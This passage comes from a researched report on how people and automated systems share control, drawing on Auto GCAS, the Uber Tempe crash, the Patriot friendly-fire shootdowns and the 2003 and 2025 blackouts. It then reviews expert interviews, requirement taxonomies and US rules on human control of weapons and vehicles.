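An F-16 pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn, or concentrate so hard on a target that he doesn't notice the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying into the ground in aircraft they could still control. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that pulls the aircraft up when this is about to happen. The US Air Force began installing it in F-16s in September 2014, and the F-35 received it in 2019.

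The software repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up immediately, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes control when the path has almost no room left above the ground. In a simplified case, an upright aircraft diving at speed $v$ and angle $\theta$ pulls up along a circular arc, and the software has to act at a height of

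$$h = \frac{v^2}{a}\,(1-\cos\theta) + m$$

where $a$ is the acceleration that bends the path upwards and $m$ is a safety margin. With $a$ at 40 metres per second squared, a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second needs 134 metres plus the margin. A 60-degree dive at 250 metres per second needs 781 metres, and each second spent rolling upright first costs another 217 metres. Popular Science describes two cases in which pilots had passed out over Nevada. The software took over at about 2,600 feet (790 metres) in one and 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) in the other. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery.

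The system is designed to act this late because fighter pilots often fly low or dive at targets on purpose, and interrupting them would be a nuisance and possibly a danger. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that it activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. Waiting also helps to distinguish a deliberate dive from a mistake, because a pilot who had seen the ground would normally have pulled up already, and one who is still diving at the last moment probably needs help. In one of the first saves, during a steep strafing attack, the system acted "at the very last possible second", a programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine.

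Sources report different numbers of saves. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The counts probably differ because they date from different times and cover different aircraft.

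These cases are strong evidence, since an unconscious pilot in a dive would very probably have died without the system. The laboratory's estimate that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes is harder to check, because that requires knowing how many equipped aircraft still hit the ground, and the crash rates per flying hour before and after installation.

The counts also provide little evidence of how much pilots trust the system. According to Defence Blog, it runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, so it can save someone who has never thought about it. Trust matters because pilots can override the system, and they would have reason to if it often pulled up unnecessarily. Too much trust could also be harmful if pilots took more risks because they expected a rescue. The public counts include little more than a dozen saves, so most pilots have probably never needed the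 system and judge it by training and colleagues' stories. Yearly figures for overrides and unnecessary pull-ups would show much more clearly how their trust has changed since 2014.

### Taking control and handing it over

Auto GCAS takes control from a highly trained pilot, while a Level 3 car hands control to a driver who usually has no training for it. Who should have control depends on more than skill. A pilot who is unconscious or hasn't noticed the ground can't use his skill, and the software only has to do one thing, which engineers could define and test in advance. A Level 3 car often hands over control because it has encountered something its designers did not prepare it for, and the driver has to work out what that is.

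Auto GCAS returns control when the aircraft is climbing away from the ground, which gives the pilot time to recover. A take-over request in a car may instead give the driver control with an obstacle seconds away. Automatic emergency braking is closer to Auto GCAS, since it also handles one well-defined danger at the last moment and leaves the vehicle in a safer state.

The comparison is limited because an F-16 pulling up usually has empty sky above it, whereas a car that brakes or swerves may be hit by other traffic. The ground is also fixed and mapped, while pedestrians and other cars move. These differences make it harder to identify the last safe moment for a car to act, and acting too early will annoy the driver or cause a rear-end collision.

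### Drone groups at war

The Ukrainian bomber and cargo groups described earlier are evidence that one person can direct several drones in combat. In the cargo system, each drone needs manual control only at the end of its flight, and staggered launches mean that the drones get there one at a time, which suggests how one person can handle several.

In an invented example, five drones each fly on their own for 20 minutes and then need 3 minutes of manual control. If they take off 3 minutes apart, the operator can finish with each one just as the next arrives. If they all take off together, the last has to wait 12 minutes, and by then its battery might have run out or the enemy might have stopped it. Even with perfectly planned launches, jamming or a strong headwind could delay the first drone by 3 minutes, so that it arrived with the second. The number of drones one person can manage therefore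 depends on the timetable, which an enemy can disrupt, as well as on the software.

Public accounts don't show how often this happens. Armed forces have reason to hide how many drones they lose, how often an operator has to rescue one, and which kinds of jamming cause the most trouble, since the enemy could use this information. They also have reason to publicise successes. When one Ukrainian battalion doubled its deliveries, the control software could have been the cause, but so could more drones, better weather or weaker jamming. The figures needed to separate these causes will probably stay secret while the war continues.

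## What accident investigations found

Figures from daily use can show how often a known problem occurs, while accident investigators can work out how it arose in a single case by comparing logs, wreckage and witness accounts. In four cases, official investigators examined what the machine did, what people could see, how long they had to act and who could have intervened. People had a minute or less to act when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 and when US missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The other two cases, the blackouts of 2003 in North America and 2025 in Spain and Portugal, built up over a longer time.

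### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee, the "operator", sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

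| Time before impact | Software's label for the pedestrian | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | None yet | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | Radar detects her; software sees no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Software treats her as stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Still "stationary" |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Software predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
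| 3.8–2.7 s | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Prediction alternates too |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | "Stationary" again |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Software predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | She is partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | Software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes |
| 1 s | Bicycle | Operator looks up |
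| 0.2 s | Bicycle | Car sounds an alert and starts to slow gently |
| 0.02 s | Bicycle | Operator turns the wheel |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It predicted an object's path from its type and its earlier positions. Whenever it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

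When the software finally predicted a collision, the car could avoid it only by braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared. Uber had designed the software to delay braking for one second in such cases, because the company worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. If the crash was still unavoidable afterwards, the car would slow down gently rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe.

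A rough calculation shows what this rule cost. The car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 19.3 metres per second (43 mph). If it had braked at its 7-metre limit from that moment, it would have hit her at

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 7 \times 22} \approx 8 \text{ metres per second}$$

or about 18 mph. Brakes take time to reach full force, so the real speed would have been higher, but probably still well below 39 mph.

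The Volvo also had emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed. But Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organisation, also tested a standard car of the same model with a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

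The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. The car came out of a bend 74 metres from the point of impact and needed about 22 metres to stop with full braking, which left 52 metres, or about 2.6 seconds, to react. The software predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average take-over time in experiments. An alarm at that point would have been too late for almost anyone, so the operator could have prevented the crash only by noticing the danger before the software did.

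The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. It also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, which makes it debatable whether her inattention should be considered the main cause. She had chosen to watch a show even though Uber banned phones. But Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. It also rarely checked the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, even though it had already caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber's decisions are the more useful cause to study when designing a safer test programme, because a company can change its software and supervision but can't hire people whose attention never lapses.

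The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require companies to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads, and that Arizona require a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before granting a permit. Uber brought back the second operator, installed cameras that raise an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds, and removed the one-second delay. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The simulation shows that Uber fixed the faults that caused this crash, but gives little evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

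### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Patriot is a US ground-based air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Soldiers on the ground, not the pilots, were supervising the automation, so the shootdowns are evidence about supervised automation in air warfare rather than about pilots working with autonomous wingmen. Armed wingmen must also identify targets correctly, however.

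The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent happened to match the criteria.

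Patriot also sent the Tornado an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically with a code. The Tornado did not reply. Its IFF equipment had a fault, probably in the power supply, and the cockpit gave the crew no warning. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second type of query.

The soldiers saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Equipment that would have connected them to headquarters was still on its way from the United States, so they relayed messages by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. They fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

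The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) says that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had let officers' wider situational awareness skills atrophy. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that earlier tests had revealed misclassifications, but crew training did not cover them. The Army's board of inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

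### When "ready" meant "fire"

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for over 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Army guidance originally advised against using automatic mode, but ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control every step of an engagement. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to rely on automatic mode.

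After the Tornado's loss, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone would take a second look before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the officer in charge at the battalion's command post ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found none, and hit the F/A-18.

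Accounts of the original error differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the military's conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In Hawley's later account, the track did not correspond to any real object. The two accounts suggest different technical fixes, either for recognising aircraft or for rejecting interference. In both, however, several people agreed without independent evidence, and a second opinion based on the same data adds little protection.

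The standby rule gave one order two meanings, although it seemed to add a human decision. The officer in effect authorised the launch while thinking he could still decide whether to fire. A separate "fire" command would have preserved that second decision, but it would have slowed the response to a real missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence department, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the Iraq war. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles there, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even a very rare error could kill a friendly crew. The board recommended more operator control, better identification friend or foe (IFF) and better data sharing between air defence systems.

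Hawley doubts that operator control is enough by itself. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew can't judge when to overrule it. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley thinks it left too little time to stop most ballistic missiles. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested against them.

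By 2017 the Army had added more checks on firing decisions and started teaching crews to question Patriot's classifications. But according to Hawley, training had not become much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events didn't follow the script. He had warned the Army about these problems in 1992, so he has a stake in being right, though the findings of the two boards support his main points.

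Identification failed again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea. Nobody died. *Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) reports that the ship's IFF and its data link with other ships and aircraft had been failing for weeks. According to the Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just come on duty and did not know about the IFF fault. The US Navy blamed poor training between the ship and its strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on board, meaning colleagues did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. The incident is better evidence about missing information than about automation, since the Navy's summary doesn't say that the ship's weapons fired automatically.

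### The North American blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without electricity. AI played no part in it. The local utility, FirstEnergy, had ordinary alarm software that was supposed to alert operators when a line disconnected or a voltage went outside its limits. The software stopped working at about 14:14, and the operators got no warning that it had failed.

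*Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reports that by 13:13 one operator was worried about low voltage and had asked for more voltage support. But staff regarded the voltages as normal for FirstEnergy's grid. The grid was within its limits until shortly before 15:05, according to a summary of the official timeline by the trade outlet BTW Media. At 15:05:41, a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected. Its power shifted to other lines, and more of them failed over the next hour. The failures then spread too fast for anyone to contain.

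FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had gone wrong. Under the N-1 rule, they should have rearranged the grid after losing a line, but they did not know they had lost one. Neighbouring operators phoned to report signs of trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff saw no alarms to confirm them.

Silence can be a warning if alarms are normally frequent. In a control room that averages six alarms an hour at random times, only about one hour in 400 would pass without an alarm by chance. Software could flag such a gap, or send a test alarm every few minutes and warn the operators if it did not arrive. Either method would follow Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously.

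In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, attributes the blackout to the decisions and failures of people and organisations rather than to broken software. The final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force lists four groups of causes: poor understanding of the system, poor situation awareness, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the regional coordinators who were meant to oversee the grid.

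This is partly an argument about responsibility, since FirstEnergy had to trim its trees whether or not its alarms worked. But asking what would have happened with working alarms is more useful for learning how people and machines fail together. Operators would have had about an hour to act after the first line failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* reports that investigators concluded FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area. Working alarms would therefore have given the operators a real chance to prevent it, provided they understood the danger and were willing to cut off their own customers.

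The task force made 46 recommendations, starting with replacing voluntary reliability rules with mandatory ones. ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that the task force also called for better training and certification of operators. Better alarm software alone would not have solved the problems with trees, training and weak oversight.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

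Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025, in another blackout that AI did not cause. A 49-member expert panel, chaired by experts from two transmission system operators unaffected by the blackout, published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, the panel found a combination of causes, including power oscillations, gaps in voltage control, and generators that disconnected or quickly reduced their output.

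In 2003 the early warning sign was low voltage, but in 2025 the problem was high voltage. Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while power stations and special devices can absorb it and lower the voltage. If too little equipment can absorb it, the voltage rises until generators disconnect to avoid damage.

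In the half hour before the blackout, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes. Operators reduced the swings by connecting more lines within Spain and cutting exports to France. These measures also left the lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage. The voltage was still within limits at first, but it had become more likely to rise too high.

The first generators disconnected at 12:32, and the whole collapse took about 90 seconds, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Some of these generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss could push it higher and cause further losses. Suppose each disconnection triggers an average of $r$ more. If $r$ is 0.5, one failure leads to about two disconnections in total and the process stops, but if $r$ is 1.2, the number of disconnections grows at every step until few generators are left. Small differences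 in voltage or protection settings can therefore determine whether a disturbance stays minor or becomes a blackout.

Operators could not have diagnosed the problem and found a remedy in 90 seconds. Only automatic voltage control could have responded during the collapse. The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel regarded the grid's inability to control high voltage as a key factor. The operators' best opportunity came earlier, before any generator had disconnected, when the danger was much harder to recognise. The Uber operator also had to act before the machine gave a clear warning.

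Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula* lists operators' poor visibility of small generators among the root causes. Many rooftop and other small solar installations disconnect automatically when their local voltage gets too high. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* notes that this can happen even when the voltage on the high-voltage grid is acceptable. An operator could therefore see a normal voltage on the high-voltage grid while losing generation that the control room could not observe directly.

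Spain and Portugal lost a combined 31,500 megawatts of consumption. Restoring the grid took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, roughly 500 times as long as the collapse. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) recommends ways to make the system more secure and improve coordination. Advice on line overloads, such as GridOptions gives, would not have dealt with the main problem. An AI adviser might have helped in the half hour before the collapse if it had shown how each remedy for the swings would affect the voltage, but the blackout is not evidence that it would have.

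### Hindsight and missing denominators

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Investigators know which symbol on a screen was an aircraft and when silence meant that an alarm had failed, but the people involved had to pick these clues out from others that turned out not to matter.

The Army board that investigated the F/A-18 shootdown recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", because it judged that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Judgments of the Tornado case risk the same bias. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, but a crew that waited when a real anti-radiation missile was coming might have died.

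The Uber operator's behaviour shows that an outcome can change how people judge an action. About 23 minutes before the crash, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Her last look down lasted about five seconds. The earlier lapse was arguably more dangerous, but without the crash it would probably have stayed unnoticed on a company recording. To learn how common such lapses are, investigators would also have to sample uneventful trips.

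Because of the same gap, no one can calculate a failure rate from accidents alone. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements in 2003 (18%) hit friendly aircraft. Across the 41,000 coalition sorties, Patriot shot down one friendly aircraft per 20,500 sorties. The first figure measures how often a decision to fire was wrong, and the second measures the average risk of a flight. Neither measures how likely Patriot is to misclassify an aircraft, because radars could observe the same flight many times and crews may have caught some errors.

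Uber's cars had covered the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. A rate of one death per 50,000 trips would be misleading because it counts only the route where the death happened. Even with complete mileage, one death is too few for a useful rate. If one accident happens in some period, the true average for such a period could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 accidents. Companies and armed forces also change their systems after an accident, so any rate would describe the system as it was before those changes.

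### Failure modes by setting

Public investigations of drone swarm failures are scarce, but this does not show that swarms are safe. Militaries keep many details secret, and a cheap drone that crashes without hurting anyone rarely justifies an inquiry. In combat, it can also be impossible to tell whether jamming, gunfire, software or the operator caused a failure. Knowledge of swarm failures therefore comes mostly from tests, which cover only the problems that researchers thought of or happened to encounter.

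The swarm column in the table below is therefore based on experiments, exercises and theory. The other columns are based mainly on the four investigations, with two examples from robotaxis in daily use. The entries for air warfare describe ground crews and the aircraft they hit, because uncrewed wingmen have no comparable record.

| Failure mode | Automated cars | Drone swarms | Air warfare | Power grids |
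|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine misreads the situation | Uber's software kept changing its label for a pedestrian | A drone reports an object as a person | Patriot classified a Tornado as a missile | Inverters disconnected over local voltage while the main grid was within limits |
| Person relies on the machine too much | Uber's operator watched a show | Operator accepts a false report without checking the video | Crews trusted Patriot's classification, as trained | Operators took silent alarms to mean that all was well |
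| A safeguard stops working without warning | Software held back the brakes and gave no alert | One robot's compass error spreads to its neighbours | The Tornado's cockpit did not show the IFF fault | FirstEnergy's alarm software failed unnoticed |
| Too little time once the danger is clear | 1.2 seconds in Tempe | Several drones need manual control at once | About one minute for the Tornado | About 90 seconds in 2025, but about an hour in 2003 |
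| A human action has an unintended effect | A remote assistant's wrong answer sent a Waymo past a school bus | Repeating an order keeps a swarm from settling | "Ready" allowed Patriot to fire | Measures against power swings raised the voltage |
| One cause affects many units | A power cut made many robotaxis ask for help at once | Jamming or a network failure cuts off the whole group | Two batteries and a command centre accepted the same false track | Each disconnection made others more likely |

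## What experts, requirement documents and laws ask for

Designers and regulators have to decide in advance what people and machines must be able to do. Experts in different industries give broadly similar answers in interviews, but written requirements and laws vary more, especially on how much time a person should get to respond.

### Equal partner or clever tool

In 2020, Rieth and Hagemann interviewed 28 experts from aviation, rail, cars, nuclear power and other fields for *Automation as an equal team player for humans?* (2021). The experts disagreed about whether automation can be an equal team player, but they agreed that responsibility stays with people. Their views showed no pattern by industry.

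Experts may disagree partly because they mean different things by "equal". An uncrewed wingman could be better at finding radars than the pilot it flies with, but have no authority to decide whether to attack them. One expert might call it an equal because of its skill, while another might not because only the pilot can be held accountable.

Developers of AI for aviation raised a similar doubt in a more recent workshop. *Human-AI Teaming – Challenges from a Practitioner's Perspective* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) reports the concerns of 20 people who work on digital assistants for cockpits, air traffic control and airports. Some wondered whether they wanted teaming at all or "just a tool". They described their current products as tools that deliver information, and thought intermediate steps should come before an artificial teammate.

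The participants wrote roughly 100 notes. Fifteen were about designing the system around its user and 11 about trust, but only five were about errors and four about dividing up tasks. These counts are weak evidence of what matters most, because the session lasted only 25 minutes, each group discussed an assistant that its own members were not building, and the group with the longest list won a badge.

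In the few notes about errors, the developers asked what should happen when an assistant is wrong or stops working, and who is then responsible. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues compared the notes with the National Academies' research agenda and found that the agenda concentrates on detecting bias and making AI aware of its limits, with less on what to do once the AI has failed.

### Which people are responsible

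The statement "responsibility stays with people" does not specify whether those people are the users or the manufacturer. In Mbelekani and Bengler's *Interdisciplinary Industrial Design Strategies for Human-Automation Interaction* (2022), based on interviews with 20 experts on cars, trucks, farm machines and aircraft, one car expert said that once a manufacturer allows drivers to take their hands off the steering wheel, the manufacturer takes responsibility and its system has to deal with the whole situation.

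Another car expert pointed out that pilots are trained, while manufacturers expect car buyers to understand a system without special training. A third assumed that drivers would make mistakes and planned for "graceful failure". Manufacturers also have a commercial reason not to supervise drivers too strictly, because customers find frequent reminders annoying. One expert mentioned people using a drinks can to fool the sensor that checks whether they are holding the wheel.

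Fighter pilots may take more of the responsibility on themselves. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* describes interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents of a developing machine teammate. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might keep trusting it if it acted unethically while still learning, but they would probably lose trust if it did the same thing once they thought it had matured.

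A pilot who regards an autonomous wingman as mature may keep trusting it after a software update that made it worse at some task. A pilot who thinks the wingman is still learning may excuse a fault that engineers should fix before it flies again.

Parnell, a human factors researcher at the University of Southampton, and her co-workers interviewed six drone operators and found that past experience also shaped their trust. Few operators have experience with swarms, so they may bring expectations from flying single drones. Someone used to correcting a drone as soon as it strays could easily interrupt a swarm that only needs time to settle.

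### What control-room experts expect

Svensson, Osvalder and Borell (2024), in *Navigating the Future Control Room*, interviewed 16 people in the Nordic countries, most of them from nuclear power and three from transmission system operators. Eleven thought that more automation could turn the operator into an observer, and six worried about losing skills and knowledge, which are essentially the concerns Bainbridge raised four decades earlier.

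Supporters of automation replied that advanced safety systems give operators more time to assess a situation. This is plausible for a nuclear reactor with passive cooling, which relies on gravity or natural circulation instead of pumps that someone has to start. That extra time is harder to provide on a grid, where power shifts to other lines as soon as one disconnects.

The three grid experts disagreed about automation. One was strongly against it and could not imagine AI managing such a complex system. The other two were positive, because balancing tasks had already become more automated and they needed better tools as the grid became less predictable. They also said that new tools arrive so often that they are hard to fit into working routines.

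Svensson and colleagues report that operators currently often analyse incoming data individually and hold a short meeting if they disagree. Interviewees hoped that decision support would remove this uncertainty. But disagreement can reveal that someone has missed something. If every operator starts from the same recommendation, they may agree more often without being more accurate, much as several Patriot crews accepted the same false track. It might be safer for operators to record their own view before they see the software's recommendation.

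### Requirements on paper

Engineers need requirements that are more specific than an expert's request for trust or better displays. In 2018 MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published a guide that groups requirements for human-machine teams into ten themes, such as observability, calibrated trust and common ground. The requirements are general so that engineers can adapt them. For example, a system should give its operator enough information about a developing event to intervene effectively.

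How much information is enough depends on the setting. A grid operator might need to know which line is overloaded, how many minutes remain to act and which remedies would still work. A driver with eight seconds to react could not use that much information, and might only need to see which lane is blocked.

In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023) derived requirements from two jobs, flying an airliner as the only pilot and crewing a space mission beyond low Earth orbit. For each case they analysed documents, interviewed experts, mapped the decisions involved and tested a prototype that let people delegate tasks to a machine. They then combined the results with recent experiments and grouped the requirements under team roles, types of autonomous teammate, ways of interacting, and training.

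People in these studies preferred a teammate with human-like features, such as conversation and social skills. But Tokadlı and Dorneich cite evidence that such features raise expectations, and that trust falls if the machine cannot meet them. A feature that people prefer is therefore not necessarily a good requirement. For example, a pilot might expect a wingman that chats fluently to have judgement that it lacks. Tokadlı and Dorneich say that more work is needed to verify and validate the requirements.

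*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, July 2026) is the broadest collection of requirements. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, reports and papers into six categories with 21 subcategories. The researchers then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Every requirement fitted a category, and 92% also fitted a subcategory.

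The table shows how the 448 were distributed. They came from six domains, of which defence and aerospace are the closest to this subject.

| Category | What it covers | All six domains | Defence | Aerospace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Seeing each other's state and plans | 70 | 12 | 10 |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and who can change it | 62 | 17 | 6 |
| Communication and decision support | Advice, explanations and displays | 131 | 8 | 24 |
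| Safety and risk | Safe modes, recovery and override | 60 | 4 | 3 |
| Performance monitoring | How well each partner is doing | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| Capabilities and authority | What each partner must be able to do | 104 | 14 | 13 |
| Total | | 448 | 58 | 61 |

The published table gives 7 for information sharing in defence, but the subcategories add up to 12, which is also the number needed to reach the total of 58. The totals for defence and aerospace are correct, but some of those for other domains are wrong.

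Control and coordination was the largest category in defence. Eleven of its 17 requirements were about the range of control, meaning the options between steering a machine by hand and letting it act alone. Only eight of the 390 requirements from the other five domains were about this. In aerospace, communication and decision support came first.

The defence and aerospace figures each come from only two documents, so a different pair could have given a different ranking. One defence document is about adjustable collaboration, so its many requirements for adjusting control are unsurprising. The other is about whether people accept security robots. In aerospace, one document covers emergency landings with future cockpits and the other covers a workstation for coordinating air traffic over cities. Both jobs depend heavily on advice and displays.

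### Little about failure

Only one of the 448 requirements was about recovering from a failure, and it came from social robotics. Four were about overriding a machine or shutting it down, and none were about warning users when a problem is beyond what a decision aid can handle. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that there is a real gap in how people specify these teams.

These counts may overstate the gap. Another 15 requirements dealt with safe modes and safe states, which also matter when something fails. The first collection, which drew more on official standards, had 11 requirements on failure recovery and another 11 on override and shutdown. Nine of the 19 sources in the second collection were papers from a single research conference, and researchers there were probably more interested in how a robot behaves when it works than when it fails.

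An engineer who relied on such papers would still miss requirements that matter in accidents. For example, Uber's test car delayed braking for one second without alerting the operator. A US Federal Aviation Administration design standard in the first collection recommends that early warnings of an automation failure allow for the time the user needs to adjust. For cars, Liang and colleagues similarly propose adding a buffer to the driver's predicted take-over time.

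Mavridou and colleagues also showed their categories to five specialists. All five thought it essential that a machine monitor how its human partner is doing, but said this is difficult because attention and understanding are harder to measure than physical performance. They also questioned the assumption that the person always controls the machine, since a machine sometimes has to overrule a person for a short time, as automatic ground collision avoidance does in the F-16.

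### How experts can agree while documents differ

Rieth and Hagemann found no industry-specific pattern, while Mavridou and colleagues found that the emphasis on different requirements varied by domain. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Interviews about teaming in general bring out needs that most jobs share, such as knowing what the machine is doing. Counting requirements shows how much of a document is devoted to each need. A pilot and a factory worker both need safety and good displays, but rules for the factory will have many more pages on keeping people out of a robot's reach.

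The taxonomy is evidence of common ground, because the same six categories covered every domain and their overall shares were similar in the two collections. Communication and decision support made up 28% of the first collection and 29% of the second.

The interviews could also have missed real differences between industries. The 28 people were spread over many fields, so finding no pattern among the few in each is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose there were four experts from each of seven industries, and three of the four in one industry believed in equal partnership but only one of the four in another did. Even if opinion in both industries was evenly split, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

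Neither finding is much help in comparing cars with grids. The second collection covered six domains (aerospace, emergency response, healthcare, manufacturing, defence and social robotics) and had no category for road vehicles or power grids. Adding cars would probably have increased the share for performance monitoring, since car makers already have to check whether drivers are paying attention. The functions that AI4REALNET recommends are a better guide for grids.

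### Direct and indirect control

Laws also have to define human control. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares US policy on weapons and on automated vehicles, and distinguishes direct from indirect control. Under direct control, a person operates the machine, or watches it and can override it, either on the spot or remotely. Under indirect control, people determine the machine's behaviour beforehand through design, testing and legal review, and perhaps through ethical rules for unavoidable accidents.

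The documents studied date from 2012 to 2018, so the details are historical. The Department of Defense wanted people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of Transportation, by contrast, had stopped assuming that a vehicle would have a human driver. Among the states, Illinois required someone in the driver's seat who was ready to take over, California accepted a remote operator, and Florida required no human driver in the vehicle.

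The US government avoided the phrase "human control" for weapons. Its delegation to a group of experts on autonomous weapons argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve each strike controls the weapon but exercises little judgement. This is a fair objection to counting approvals. But the same argument also lets a government claim that people exercised judgement over a weapon nobody can stop once it is in use, because they judged its design in advance.

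The ability to override a machine is of little use without enough time to do it. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a hypothetical weapon whose operator has only a very short time to veto an attack, and ask whether a person controls it. They found no specific guidelines on how operators should use such a veto. Under the directive, the Deputy Secretary of Defense could waive the requirements for testing and for operators to be able to intervene in cases of "urgent military operational need", a term the directive did not define.

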